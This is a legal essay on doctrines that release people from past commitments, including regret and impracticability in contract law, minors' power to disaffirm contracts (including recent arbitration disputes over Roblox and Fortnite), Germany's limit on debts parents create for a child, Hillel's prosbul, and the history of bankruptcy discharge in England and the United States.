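# Legal doctrines that release people from their past commitments

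## How the law holds people to their commitments and how it lets them go

Contract law is the set of rules courts use to enforce private agreements. Its starting principle, *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept), is that people must do what they promised even if they no longer want to. Most legal systems also have a smaller set of rules that release people from commitments. A minor can undo a purchase, a bankrupt can be freed from debts, anyone who has signed a will can revoke it, and no court will order an employee to return to a job. Each of these is a release, a legal event that ends or weakens a commitment that nobody has performed. Releases remain exceptions and need a reason because they usually hurt the counterparty, the person with a right to the performance.

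### Which promises bind

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is the standard American statement of the rules. It is a treatise from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practitioners. It has no formal force, but according to Open Casebook's *Remedies*, a set of teaching materials, courts often cite it as if it were law. It defines a contract as a promise "for the breach of which the law gives a remedy" (quoted in *Contracts, Condensed*).

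To be enforceable, a promise must be part of an agreement, which courts look for in the parties' words and conduct rather than their private intentions. In a 1911 opinion that appears in Open Casebook's *Reality and Illusion*, Judge Learned Hand wrote that even if twenty bishops proved a party had privately meant something else, the usual meaning of the words would still bind, barring a mutual mistake or something like it. The promise must also be part of an exchange, which lawyers call consideration, so a promise of a gift is usually unenforceable. In a review of *Changing Your Mind*, contracts scholar E. Allan Farnsworth's 1998 book on regretted decisions, Eric Posner gives the example of someone who is promised $100 and buys a $100 gadget on credit because of it. That person will generally get nothing in court.

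Posner also gives what I take to be... 

the most plausible reason for enforcing promises at all: it lets people make commitments that others will pay for. A bank will not lend to a house buyer who cannot legally commit to repaying. The power to bind oneself is therefore worth something to the person who uses it, and a borrower whom any court would excuse on request could not borrow.

### Regret is no excuse

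Once a promise meets these conditions, a change of mind does not undo it. *Binding Future Selves* (Matsumura, 2014), a study of people who have changed since they signed a contract, collects the legal authorities for this rule. A Vermont court said assent is judged at "the point of agreement, not performance", and courts in several other states interpret a contract's words by what the parties intended when they made it.

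*Crabby's, Inc. v. Hamilton* (2008), a Missouri case in the Open Casebook materials on remedies, illustrates the rule. In May 2003 the buyers agreed to pay $290,000 for a restaurant in Joplin. They arranged a bank loan, took a key to start cleaning, and put the utilities in their own name. Two days before closing they pulled out, complaining of tax liens and missing items, including two used televisions and a couple of mirrors. Within a week they made an offer on another building, which they bought for $170,000. The seller took almost a year to find a new buyer, who paid $235,000, and the court held the original buyers liable for $95,547.30.

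Farnsworth looked for the pattern behind such results. His survey went beyond contract law to include wills and people who begin a rescue and then change their minds. He identified six principles, of which only two carry much weight on Posner's reading. One protects people who have relied on a decision. The other gives effect to intentions, so someone who meant a decision to be irrevocable cannot revoke it. Neither gives any standing to what lawyers and philosophers call the later self, the person as they are when the commitment falls due, including any changes since they made it. Farnsworth considered that idea and concluded that it "has had no significant impact on the courts".

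Posner objects that the reliance principle is circular, since people rely on legal enforcement only because courts already enforce promises. Farnsworth knew of the objection and answered that people may also rely on promises for reasons outside the law. This dispute is about why promises bind and does not affect Farnsworth's finding about the later self. Matsumura challenges that finding more directly, saying that Farnsworth "spoke too soon" because some courts have since relied on a changed self in disputes over embryos and parentage. But Matsumura presents those decisions as a departure from ordinary contract law, where Farnsworth's finding still holds.

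### When the world changes instead

In a 1983 article that Matsumura discusses at length, the legal scholar Anthony Kronman distinguished two ways people can become unhappy with a contract. Someone who misjudged the facts feels disappointment, but can still see why the deal once looked sensible. Someone whose goals have changed, say through a religious conversion, feels regret because the contract has become pointless or even repugnant to them, although all their assumptions about the world were right.

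Contract law sometimes excuses people who were wrong about the facts when they signed, under the doctrine of mistake, or about what would happen afterwards, under the doctrines of impracticability and frustration. According to the Open Casebook chapter on these doctrines, nineteenth-century judges gave little relief for wrong predictions, reasoning that a person who cannot do what they promised can always pay damages instead.

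*Revolting Developments* (Wirtz, 2012) describes a contractor, Leonard, who agreed in 1868 to put up a building in St. Paul, Minnesota. The building collapsed at three storeys, then again on his second attempt, because the site was quicksand. The court held that he should have drained the land. By 1916 the California Supreme Court was more forgiving to a contractor who had agreed to take earth and gravel from a site and hit the water table. It treated an extreme cost as equivalent to impossibility, but said that a cost merely higher than expected was not enough.

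Under the modern Restatement rule, a promisor who pleads impracticability must point to an event after signing that made performance impracticable. The promisor must not have been at fault, the contract must have rested on the basic assumption that the event would not happen, and neither the contract's language nor the circumstances may have put the risk on the promisor. Many courts also refuse relief if the event was foreseeable. The test for frustration is almost the same, except that performance is still possible but has lost its purpose. For example, if a tenant rents a balcony for one afternoon to watch a parade and the city cancels the parade, the tenant can still use the balcony but has lost the reason for renting it. Givati and Kaplan (2022) observe in *A New Theory of Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration* that these doctrines were central to contract disputes after the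 COVID-19 pandemic.

None of this helps Kronman's convert. Suppose a caterer signs a two-year contract to supply pork and then adopts a religion that forbids it. Pork is as easy to supply as before, and the customer still wants it. The caterer also couldn't have solved the problem by promising to deliver "unless I change my mind". Bagchi (2018) points out in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* that contract lawyers call such a promise illusory, because it commits the speaker to nothing.

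Some releases depend on the condition of the person who made the commitment, or on what enforcing it would do to them now. A minor who undoes a contract does not have to show that anything unexpected happened, and neither does someone rewriting a will.

### What breaking a promise costs

Suppose a painter promises to paint a house for $1,000 and then backs out, and the cheapest competent substitute charges $1,300. The painter owes the homeowner the $300 difference, but no court will order the painter to do the work.

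The $300 is expectation damages, money that puts the counterparty where performance would have put them. The homeowner expected a painted house for $1,000 and, with the award, has one. Under the Restatement formula, damages equal the value of the lost performance plus any other loss from the breach, minus whatever the counterparty saved by not having to perform. If the homeowner had already paid a $400 deposit, the award would be $700, which is the $1,300 for the substitute minus the $600 still unpaid. If a substitute would do the job for $900, the homeowner would have no loss and would get only a token sum. The homeowner also cannot recover the extra cost of hiring someone at $2,000 when an equally good painter was available at $1,300, because courts do not compensate losses that the injured party could reasonably have avoided.

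The alternative is specific performance, a court order to do what was promised. Under the Restatement provisions reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement (2d) Sections on Specific Performance*, judges have discretion over whether to grant the order, and they refuse it where damages would be adequate. The main exceptions are land and unique goods, for which money may not buy a substitute. Courts do not order personal service at all. Civil-law countries such as France and Germany instead treat an order to perform as the normal remedy, although they too exclude employment. Dagan and Heller (2023) report in *Specific Performance* that the two traditions seem to be converging in some areas of practice.

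Scholars disagree about whether a painter who pays $300 instead of painting keeps the contract or breaks it. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a contractual duty amounts to a prediction that whoever does not perform must pay. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin replies that a promise to perform is not a promise to perform or pay, so the usual remedy of money damages lets people buy their way out of a wrong. Dagan and Heller defend that remedy because it protects the freedom of a person's future self. They argue that a contract gives the present self power over the future self, and that this power needs a justification. When money would serve the other party's plans about as well as performance, an order to perform takes more of the future self's freedom than the contract needs.

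Bagchi finds a similar tolerance across contract law. American litigants normally pay their own lawyers, and they cannot recover losses that were unforeseeable or that they cannot prove, so damages often fall short of the real loss. A homeowner who would have to hire a lawyer to recover $300 from a painter may well decide not to sue. But Bagchi does not claim that judges designed these rules around any view of the person, and Dagan and Heller likewise offer a reconstruction of the law rather than a history of what judges intended. The rules leave room for people who change, but they are poor evidence that courts set out to protect such people.

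### Four forms of release

If the painter is seventeen, the painter may generally cancel the contract and owe nothing for the homeowner's lost bargain. If the painter is an adult who already owes the $300, bankruptcy can wipe out the debt. In that case the original promise was valid, and the homeowner had a good claim until the bankruptcy court's order, called a discharge, ended the painter's personal liability.

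A will is different because the commitment never becomes final. A painter who leaves the business to a nephew can leave it to someone else next week, and the nephew has no claim while the painter is alive. The original example, with a solvent adult, shows the mildest form of release. The painter has broken a contract and must pay damages, but does not have to do the work.

### Void, voidable and waiver

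Lawyers distinguish a void contract, which never bound anyone, from a voidable one, which binds until the protected party, and only that party, chooses to undo it. *Voidable*, by Lehman and Phelps, lists fraud, duress, mistake and lack of capacity among the usual grounds for undoing a contract. *Classes of Contract as to Validity*, a treatise excerpt on Chest of Books, warns that statutes and judges often use "void" for contracts that are only voidable.

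If the seventeen-year-old painter's contract were void, the painter could not hold the homeowner to the $1,000 either. Because it is voidable, the painter can keep the contract if it is a good bargain or drop it if it is a bad one, and the homeowner has to wait for the painter to decide.

A right of release is also worth less if its holder can sign it away. In *Crabby's* the court defined waiver as the "intentional relinquishment of a known right". The buyers' contract was to end automatically unless they produced a written loan commitment within thirty days. They never did, but they continued with the purchase for weeks after the deadline and so lost their right of release. By then they knew what they were giving up. An advance waiver, in which a person gives up a right of release in the same document that creates the commitment, is a harder case.

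Contract law lets parties waive release for impracticability in advance. Wirtz notes that a party can agree to perform "come hell or high water", and must then pay damages even if performance becomes impossible. Dagan and Heller treat the bar on ordering personal service as mandatory, so no clause can remove it. The difference makes sense if a release exists to protect people from their own earlier decisions, because an advance waiver is another such decision, and any counterparty with a standard form would ask for one. But refusing to honour the waiver also stops people from offering a firmer commitment when that would get them a loan or a job.

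## Contracts made by minors

In the United States, a person under eighteen can sign a contract and later undo it simply because of their age when they signed. Lawyers call this the infancy doctrine. *Minor Restrictions* (Preston and Crowther, 2012) compares it with other laws about young people and dates it to before the American Constitution. Under § 14 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, people can take on only voidable contractual duties until the start of the day before their eighteenth birthday, unless a statute sets a different rule.

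### Undoing a contract or confirming it

Suppose a seventeen-year-old buys a $600 guitar and agrees to pay $50 a month. The buyer can undo the contract, but the shop cannot. A minor's act of undoing a contract is called disaffirmance. According to *What Constitutes Disaffirmance*, a treatise excerpt, any conduct that makes the minor's intention clear is enough. A letter to the shop or a lawsuit to get the money back would do. Williston writes in *The Law Of Contracts* that disaffirmance wipes out the original deal, so a minor who has returned the goods cannot later reclaim them.

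The buyer does not have to show that the guitar was a bad bargain. Some older authorities did treat contracts harmful to a minor as void from the start. Francis Wharton rejected that approach in his nineteenth-century treatise *A Commentary On The Law Of Contracts* because the likelihood of harm is too uncertain a test to produce a uniform rule.

The right to disaffirm lasts for a reasonable time after the eighteenth birthday, and how long that is depends on the circumstances. After turning eighteen, the person can instead ratify the contract by accepting it through words or conduct. If the guitar buyer keeps using the guitar and paying instalments for a year after turning eighteen, a court will probably find that they have ratified the contract, and they then owe the remaining instalments. A minor cannot ratify, because a minor's acceptance would be as voidable as the original promise.

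The buyer may therefore be an adult by the time they decide whether to cancel the contract. Courts do not consider whether the buyer has changed since the sale. The release depends on the buyer's age at signing, so an eighteen-year-old who bought a guitar as a minor can cancel the purchase simply because they found a cheaper one.

### Necessaries and false statements about age

The main exception covers necessaries, meaning things such as food, clothing and medical care that a parent or guardian cannot or will not provide. A minor who buys necessaries must pay for them, but only what they are reasonably worth. If a sixteen-year-old who has left home agrees to pay $900 a month for a room worth $700, the landlord can collect $700. Preston and Crowther describe the exception as mercy for the minor. Without it, a landlord would have good reason to turn away a teenager who had nobody else to pay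 the rent.

They also list an exception for minors who are married, in the military or abandoned by their parents, but not every court accepts it. In *Kiefer v. Fred Howe*, a 1968 Wisconsin case, a married twenty-year-old father had bought a used car when the age of majority was twenty-one. According to PastPaperHero's *Kiefer v. Fred Howe Motors, Inc*, a summary for law students, the court held that his independence did not by itself take away his power to disaffirm the contract.

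Kiefer had also signed a form stating that he was twenty-one. Some states bar a minor who lies about his age from disaffirming the contract, while others let him disaffirm but allow the adult to sue for fraud. The *Kiefer* opinion gives figures from a loan case in which the borrower's debt depended on which rule applied. If the court enforced the contract, the young borrower would owe the full note with interest and a lawyer's fee. If the lender could sue only for deceit, the borrower would owe $327, which is the $352 actually received less the $25 already repaid.

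The dealer in *Kiefer* recovered nothing because it had not proved fraud or shown that it was justified in relying on the form. Preston and Crowther say adults generally have to make a reasonable check, since they know minors have a motive to lie about their age. A Kansas statute includes a version of this rule, letting a false statement defeat disaffirmance only if the other party "had good reasons to believe" it.

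### What the minor has to give back

If the guitar comes back undamaged, the shop refunds the payments and loses little. Sellers lose more when the goods have worn out or broken, and American courts disagree about who should bear that loss.

In July 1973 James Halbman, a minor who worked at a service station in Greenfield, Wisconsin, agreed to buy a 1968 Oldsmobile from the station's manager, Michael Lemke, for $1,250. He paid $1,000 upfront and another $100 in instalments. After about five weeks a connecting rod in the engine broke. A garage repaired it for $637.40, which Halbman did not pay. In October he disaffirmed the contract by letter and asked for his money back. The garage later removed the engine and transmission to cover its bill and towed the rest of the car to Halbman's father's house. Vandals eventually damaged the car beyond repair.

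Lemke argued that Halbman should at least pay for the damage, which he valued at the amount of the repair bill. That would have cut the refund from $1,100 to $462.60. In *Halbman v. Lemke* (1980), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin awarded the full $1,100. The court held that minors must return whatever they still have, but that charging them for lost value would "bind the minor to a part of the obligation" that the law lets them avoid. It made an exception for minors who lie about their age or wrongfully damage the property. The court accepted that the doctrine sometimes protects minors at the expense of an innocent seller.

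Tennessee took a different view in *Dodson v. Shrader* (1992). Joseph Dodson was sixteen when he bought a used pick-up truck for $4,900. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Dodson V Shrader*, he paid with money borrowed from his girlfriend's grandmother, and the seller, who took him for eighteen or nineteen, never asked his age. Nine months later a mechanic suspected a burnt valve but could not be certain without opening the engine. Dodson drove the truck for another month until the engine blew up. According to Quimbee's *Dodson v. Shrader*, a hit-and-run driver also damaged the truck while the case was in the courts.

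A lower court ordered a full refund, but the Tennessee Supreme Court held that the seller could be entitled to a deduction. LexPlug's *Dodson v. Shrader* states that the deduction covers use, depreciation and any damage the minor caused deliberately or carelessly. It applies only to fair and reasonable contracts, and Casebriefs' *Dodson v. Shrader* notes that a seller who has taken advantage of the minor cannot claim it. Shrader valued the damaged truck at $500. If a court deducted the whole loss, Dodson would get back $500 of his $4,900. He might get back more, since he was not to blame for the hit-and-run.

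Both rules free the minor from the contract and from expectation damages. They differ over whether the minor must pay for benefits already received. Halbman drove the Oldsmobile for five weeks at no cost, while Dodson may have to pay for ten months' use of a truck. RVCC's *Capacity*, a college textbook chapter, identifies the Wisconsin approach as the majority rule. Some judges apply it reluctantly. The Court of Appeals of Utah (1994) followed it because precedent required it, but said that the court did not "necessarily believe in the wisdom of this approach".

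In 2011 the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment took a position closer to Tennessee's. Its § 33 gives an adult who dealt with a minor in good faith and on reasonable terms a claim for benefits the minor would otherwise keep unfairly, though a court may reduce or refuse the claim where it would defeat the protection minors are supposed to have. Preston and Crowther object that this was a minority rule with little support outside New Hampshire. They also argue that it would make the right to disaffirm too expensive to use, because a teenager would have to litigate the seller's motives and the fairness of the terms. That is a serious problem for small purchases, and *Dodson* has it too, since a court must decide whether the sale was fair and what the truck is worth before anyone knows the size of the refund.

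### Immaturity as the reason

The Wisconsin court said the doctrine protects minors from "crafty adults" who would take advantage of them in the marketplace. That explanation assumes that people under eighteen are worse than adults at judging deals, which psychologists can test.

In the 2019 study *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Grace Icenogle and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries, measuring cognitive capacity and psychosocial maturity separately. Cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, reached adult levels at around sixteen. Psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations, did not reach adult levels until after eighteen. The researchers concluded that the law could reasonably set a lower age for decisions that depend mainly on reasoning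 than for those that depend on self-restraint.

Minors make some contracts after careful thought and others on impulse. A seventeen-year-old who spends a week comparing apartment leases is relying mostly on the ability that matures early. A child who buys virtual currency in the middle of a game needs the ability that matures late. So does a nineteen-year-old making the same purchase, but the infancy doctrine does not protect nineteen-year-olds. The study therefore supports releasing younger children from nearly any contract and older teenagers from impulsive purchases. It gives less support for releasing a seventeen-year-old from a contract they considered carefully. This evidence is indirect, because the study did not cover contracts. It also compared people of different ages at one time, so some of the differences may reflect when people were born rather than how they develop.

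Courts could assess each minor's maturity instead of using a fixed age. Preston and Crowther oppose this because the inquiry would be costly and would favour businesses that go to court often. Wharton supported treating minors alike because he thought the community benefits from a period of life free of business responsibilities, so even a profitable contract should not bind a minor. He argued that minors bound only by good contracts would have an extra motive to speculate, since they would keep their gains and escape their losses. But a minor who can keep or cancel any contract already has much the same advantage.

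Critics often complain that the law holds the same teenager responsible in other settings. In 1965 the New Hampshire Supreme Court remarked that a stranger would find it odd for a minor to be liable for crimes and torts (wrongful injuries to others, such as those caused by careless driving) but not for contracts. Preston and Crowther answer that a pedestrian cannot choose which driver hits them, whereas a shop can choose its customers, ask their age and insist on dealing with a parent.

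### When adults refuse to deal with minors

A shop that takes this advice may stop selling to teenagers. The 2011 Restatement acknowledges that people without capacity are shut out of transactions that may be useful or even "vitally necessary" to them.

Preston and Crowther reply that a minor's contract is voidable, so the minor can keep a good one, but this does not help a minor with whom no adult will contract. Their better replies are that the exception for necessaries covers the most urgent needs, and that a parent can sign alongside the minor and take on the liability. They also say that the doctrine is partly meant to discourage adults from doing business with children without their parents, so some refusals show that it is working. None of these replies helps much when a capable seventeen-year-old's parents will not sign.

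The Law Reform Commission of Western Australia proposed making minors' contracts enforceable by default, reversing the existing rule, and letting courts grant relief from those prejudicial to the minor's best interests. Adults would have less reason to refuse minors as customers, but a minor with a bad contract would have to persuade a judge, and Preston and Crowther worry about the expense of doing so.

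California has a narrower solution for minors in entertainment and sport. Under § 6751 of its Family Code, a minor cannot disaffirm a contract to work as a performer or athlete if a superior court has approved it. Any party can ask for approval, and the others must be given notice and a chance to be heard. Approval covers every term, including options to extend.

A studio might want a fourteen-year-old actor for one season of a television series, with options for four more. If the series is a hit, an actor without an approved contract could disaffirm after the first season and demand more money. That risk might lead the studio to cast someone older or not make the series at all. Approval removes the risk, and the approved contract still binds the actor after eighteen. California also requires the employer to put 15 percent of the child's gross earnings in a trust, so that parents cannot spend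 everything before the child grows up.

A court's approval works like an advance waiver of the right to disaffirm, except that the minor cannot waive the right alone. A judge first examines the contract and supplies some of the judgement that the minor may lack. This review makes sense for a television series, but it would cost far more than it was worth for a $600 guitar.

### Debts that parents create for a child

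Under the German Civil Code, a contract that a child of seven or older makes without parental consent generally has no effect unless the parents approve it. Exceptions include contracts that bring the child only a legal benefit and some purchases with pocket money. Parents are also their children's legal representatives and can sign contracts in their name, so the rule does not protect children from their parents' decisions.

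A case that the Federal Constitutional Court decided on 13 May 1986 showed the danger. A father had died and left his business to his wife and two young daughters. The mother continued to run it on behalf of all three and acknowledged large business debts in her daughters' names as well as her own. The business failed, and the civil courts held the daughters liable.

The Constitutional Court ruled that this violated the daughters' general right of personality, which it derives from the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and free development. It held that parents could not have unlimited power to put their children in debt by continuing an inherited business, because young people had to be able to begin adult life without severe burdens they were not responsible for. Otherwise they would be free at eighteen only in appearance. The court left the remedy to parliament, which could require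 court approval for such transactions or limit the children's liability.

Parliament chose to limit liability through § 1629a of the Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 1999. It covers debts that parents or other representatives create for a child, debts that come with an inheritance received during childhood, and contracts that the minor made with parental consent. For all of these, the new adult is liable only up to the value of the assets they own on reaching majority.

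Suppose parents borrow €200,000 for a family business in their daughter's name as well as their own, and she has €15,000 when she turns eighteen. The lender can pursue her for that €15,000 but cannot take the salary she earns at twenty-five. She has to invoke this limit herself, but she does not have to declare bankruptcy, which is another way to shed such debts.

The limit does not apply to purchases that served only the child's personal needs, or to debts from a business that the minor ran independently with the required authorisation. Creditors also keep their claims against the parents and any guarantors, and their rights over collateral. A bank that lends to a family can therefore protect itself by securing the loan on the business premises.

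A new adult also has three months to begin leaving any partnership or group of co-heirs they belong to and to shut down any business they run. Otherwise, the law presumes that debts from the venture arose in adulthood and that everything the person now owns was already theirs at eighteen. The person can rebut both presumptions. As with American ratification, someone who carries on as an adult risks losing the protection.

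Section 1629a gives less relief than disaffirmance, because the contract survives and creditors can take everything the person owns on turning eighteen. But its justification does not depend on how well teenagers make decisions. In the 1986 case, the Constitutional Court was protecting the daughters' adult lives from choices someone else had made.

### Terms that children accept online

American courts now face versions of both problems in disputes over games and apps, where a child or parent accepts the company's terms by tapping a button. The contested term is usually an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. Claims Journal's *Roblox Wants Deluge of Child Sex Abuse Cases Moved Out of Court* (2026) reported more than 150 child-safety suits against the gaming platform Roblox in one consolidated federal proceeding, with scores of others in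 state courts. By June 2026, several judges had refused to send claims about sexual predators to arbitration, and Roblox and the messaging app Discord were appealing.

At least one of those refusals, in October 2025, rested on federal law rather than the infancy doctrine, according to The Capitol Forum's *Roblox* (2025). But in many cases the companies rely on the child having clicked to accept their terms. In a suit over the death of a thirteen-year-old girl, Roblox argues that she accepted its terms many times from the age of eight, according to El Plural's *Roblox y el suicidio de una niña de 13 años* (2026). Under the ordinary rule, the number of acceptances should make no difference, because a minor made each one and each is therefore voidable.

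Game companies have had more success arguing that the child kept playing. In *Garcia v. Roblox*, the US District Court for the Central District of California (2026) accepted that a girl had shown her intention to disaffirm by suing in April 2025. But she was still using her account in September, and the judge held that she could not keep the benefits of the contract while rejecting its obligations. A federal judge in San Diego reached a similar result in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Epic Games Wins Renewed Bid to Arbitrate Kid’s Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the judge sent a child under thirteen to arbitration after it emerged that she had opened her own account and played regularly.

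These rulings can look like ratification by a minor, which the traditional rule does not allow. The *Garcia* court relied on fairness instead, which has some logic. Halbman stopped using the Oldsmobile and tried to give it back, whereas the girl went on using Roblox after disaffirming. Still, she was suing over the platform's past conduct, not asking to keep her account on better terms, and she lost her right to have a court hear that claim by logging in again.

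A Los Angeles judge refused to apply the same reasoning in September 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Fortnite addiction keeps teen's claims out of arbitration* (2026), a teenager had disaffirmed the terms of Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, but kept playing. The judge found that his alleged addiction impaired his ability to stop, so his continued play did not revive the agreement. This ruling fits the evidence on self-restraint better than *Garcia* does. If minors need protection partly because they find exciting things hard to resist, a child's continued play is weak evidence that the child chose to be bound.

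The outcome of some cases depends on how the minor words the disaffirmance. Many arbitration clauses contain a further agreement, called a delegation clause, that lets the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration agreement is valid. In *Williams v. Moon Active*, a girl who had played the mobile game *Coin Master* disaffirmed "all contracts" with the company. In December 2025 a federal court in California left the arbitrator to decide whether the arbitration agreement was valid, because she had not specifically disaffirmed the delegation clause (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*, 2025).

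The court distinguished a 2024 California case, *J.R. v. Electronic Arts*. According to the law firm WSGR, the minor in that case had disaffirmed the entire user agreement for the game *Apex Legends*. Duane Morris, another law firm, attributes the different outcomes to the words "any" and "all". Such precise wording is a lot to expect of a child. Under the older rule, any conduct that makes the intention clear is enough.

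Courts have also disagreed about when a family member's acceptance counts. In *Garcia* the parents had created their own accounts and accepted the terms, and the judge held that it would be fair to bind their daughter through them even if her own disaffirmance had worked. Earlier, in July 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of California considered whether Roblox could bind a father through his daughter. Her account showed more than 160 purchases of Robux, the platform's virtual currency, and his debit card details were saved on her phone. Roblox argued that he had accepted its terms by making the purchases or authorising her to make them. The court found that Roblox had proved neither, and the father kept his right to sue in court.

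The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, is considering a related case. Mealey's *‘Robux’ Gambling Game Developer Says Kids Bound By Arbitration Agreement* (2026) reports that the developer of Bloxflip, a website where minors allegedly gambled with Robux, asked the court in April 2026 to overturn a lower court's refusal to order arbitration. He says he is entitled to a trial on whether the children agreed to his terms. Law360's *9th Circ. Doubts Kids Agreed To Arb. Roblox Gambling Claims* reports that one judge at the hearing asked whether he wanted nine-year-olds to testify about whether they had entered into a contract.

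## Bankruptcy discharge

Bankruptcy frees adults from valid debts because of their current finances, whereas a minor's release depends on their age at signing. *Changing Definitions of Fresh Start in U.S. Bankruptcy Law* (Whitford, 1997) describes the basic exchange, in which creditors share the debtor's property, apart from items the law exempts, and the discharge then stops them from pursuing anything the debtor acquires later.

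In England, Parliament introduced bankruptcy discharge mainly to help creditors, although it looks like mercy towards debtors. An earlier release in ancient Jewish law was merciful, but it discouraged lending.

### The seventh-year release

The Book of Deuteronomy requires creditors to cancel debts every seventh year. It also warns them not to refuse a loan to a poor neighbour because that year is near. A loan made a few months before the cancellation would be almost a gift, so lenders had a reason to refuse.

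According to the Mishnah, a rabbinic law code from around 200 CE, the sage Hillel introduced the prosbul after he saw that people had stopped lending to one another. The prosbul is a declaration before named judges that the creditor will collect any debt whenever the creditor wishes. Once the judges or witnesses sign it, the seventh year does not cancel the debt. The text appears in *Jerusalem Talmud Sheviit.10.2* on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish writings.

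Hillel's device built on an existing exception. A creditor who handed loan documents to a court could already collect after the seventh year, and Hillel let the creditor make a declaration instead. The requirements were easy to meet. According to the translator's notes, a creditor could name judges in a distant town who might never hear of the declaration. The debtor had to own some land, so that the loan resembled a mortgage, but a square inch was enough.

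Later rabbis asked how Hillel could override a biblical command. One answer in the Talmud is that biblical law required the release of debts only while the Jubilee, a return of land to its original families every fiftieth year, was also observed. After the Jubilee lapsed, the release rested on the rabbis' own authority, which made an exception easier to defend.

The story may not be historical. Aryeh Cohen, in *The Prozbul*, argues that the rabbis built it from the warning in Deuteronomy, since biblical warnings of this kind nearly always precede an account of someone doing the forbidden thing. Cohen calls this speculative. If he is right, the Mishnah is poor evidence that lenders stopped lending in Hillel's time, but it still shows that the rabbis understood how a guaranteed release makes it harder for the next borrower to get a loan. Their solution let the lender decide whether a debt would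 be released, because the declaration did not require the borrower's consent.

### Discharge as a reward for cooperation

English bankruptcy began as a way for creditors to collect from merchants. Before 1706 a bankrupt lost all their property and remained liable until they had repaid everyone in full. A bankrupt merchant had little reason to reveal hidden goods, because handing them over would reduce the debt without ending it.

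A fraud by Thomas Pitkin, a wholesale clothier, led Parliament to change the rule. Pitkin obtained cloth and other goods on credit, hid them and fled. *History of Bankruptcy Discharge* (2009), a post on the Legal History Blog, puts the value of the goods at £70,000 or £100,000, depending on the source. His creditors petitioned for a law against him, and a more general bill followed. The judges who wrote the first draft did not include discharge. They proposed life imprisonment and regular pillorying for bankrupts who did not cooperate, which the House of Lords replaced with the death penalty. Discharge was added late, "almost as an afterthought", according to *The Last Bankrupt Hanged* (Kadens, 2010). The bill became law in March 1706, which official records call 1705 because the English year then began on 25 March.

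Parliament's *An act to prevent frauds frequently committed by bankrupts* opens with the complaint that merchants went bankrupt more often to cheat their creditors than through misfortune. It gave a bankrupt thirty days after notice to surrender, answer questions under oath and hand over everything except the family's necessary clothing. Deliberately holding anything back could be punished by hanging. A bankrupt who complied was released from all existing debts and could keep five percent of what the creditors recovered, up to £200. If the estate paid less than 40 percent of the debts (eight shillings in the pound), the officials running the bankruptcy set the allowance instead. Anyone who had lost £5 in a day or £100 in the past year at cards, cock-fighting, horse races or other games got no benefit from the Act.

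Suppose a merchant owed £1,000 and had £500 of stock in the shop and £200 of cloth hidden in a friend's barn. Under the old rule, revealing the cloth would have left the merchant with nothing and still £300 in debt. Under the Act, the merchant could reveal it, keep £35 and owe nothing more. The creditors would also gain from the release, getting £665 instead of £500, ignoring expenses.

But many merchants disliked the idea, and one complained to the Lords that it made the debtor "judge, jury and all by his own oath". The following year Parliament added a requirement that four-fifths of the creditors, by number and by value of debt, consent to the discharge. In *Bankruptcy Discharge and the Emergence of Debtor Rights in Eighteenth Century England*, Carlos, Kosack and Castro Penarrieta (2015) use two surviving ledgers to estimate that between 25 and 65 percent of bankrupts obtained a discharge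 in the years just after the Act, and more than half between 1730 and 1750. They treat these figures as minimums because few ledgers survive. Historians used to think creditors rarely consented.

The death penalty had less effect. *History of Bankruptcy Discharge* records four hangings between 1712 and 1813, and Kadens explains that creditors and jurors thought execution excessive. Parliament abolished it for this offence in 1820.

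By the 1760s the jurist William Blackstone was defending discharge on a different ground, that trade requires credit and a storm can sink an honest merchant's ship. In Blackstone's view, a gentleman who lived off his land had no such excuse for failing to pay and deserved prison. Baird (2006), in *Discharge, Waiver, and the Behavioral Undercurrents of Debtor-Creditor Law*, traces how this idea changed. Earlier judges required a debtor to be honest *and* unfortunate, so someone ruined by their own imprudence did not qualify. Twentieth-century American judges spoke of the "honest *but* unfortunate" debtor, and "unfortunate" now covered anyone in serious financial trouble, including people who had caused it by borrowing foolishly.

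### Local Loan Co. v. Hunt

On 17 September 1930 a Chicago wage earner named Hunt borrowed $300 from the Local Loan Company and assigned it part of his future wages as security. He filed for bankruptcy the following March and received his discharge on 10 October 1932. Eight days later the company sued his employer for a share of the wages he had earned since the bankruptcy. Illinois courts allowed this, holding that the assignment had given the lender a property right from the day Hunt signed it and that the right survived the discharge.

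The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view in *Local Loan Co. v. Hunt* (1934). Justice George Sutherland reasoned that the discharge had ended the debt before the later wages existed, so those wages could not secure it. He added that bankruptcy gives an honest debtor "a new opportunity in life and a clear field for future effort", which would be worth little if an old creditor still owned the debtor's wages, because a worker would find "little difference between not earning at all and earning wholly for a creditor". The loan in the case was small, but the same principle would have applied to a worker who had signed away all future wages.

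Sutherland treated the power to earn a living as a personal liberty at least as much as a property right. He also thought protecting it served the public, because a worker with no reason to work might become a pauper. Neither argument depends on whether Hunt borrowed wisely. In that respect the opinion resembles the German ruling on debts that parents create for a child, which also protected a person's future working life.

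The phrase "fresh start" became the usual name for this policy. Hallinan (1986), in *The "Fresh Start" Policy in Consumer Bankruptcy*, complains that lawyers often use it as a mere label for whatever protections debtors currently have. *Local Loan* defines it more specifically to mean that old creditors may take the debtor's property but not their future earnings.

### Chapters 7 and 13

Most Americans who file for bankruptcy use one of two procedures, each named after a chapter of the Bankruptcy Code. Filing under either one immediately stops most lawsuits, wage deductions and collection calls.

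In Chapter 7 a trustee sells the debtor's non-exempt property and divides the proceeds among the creditors. The court usually grants the discharge a few months after the debtor files. Since 2005 a means test has steered people with higher incomes away from Chapter 7 if they could afford to repay a meaningful share of their debts.

In Chapter 13, the debtor keeps the property and pays creditors from income for three to five years under a court-approved plan. The plan must give unsecured creditors at least what they would have received in Chapter 7. The court discharges most of the remaining debt after the last payment. If the debtor falls behind, the court may dismiss the case, and creditors can then resume collection.

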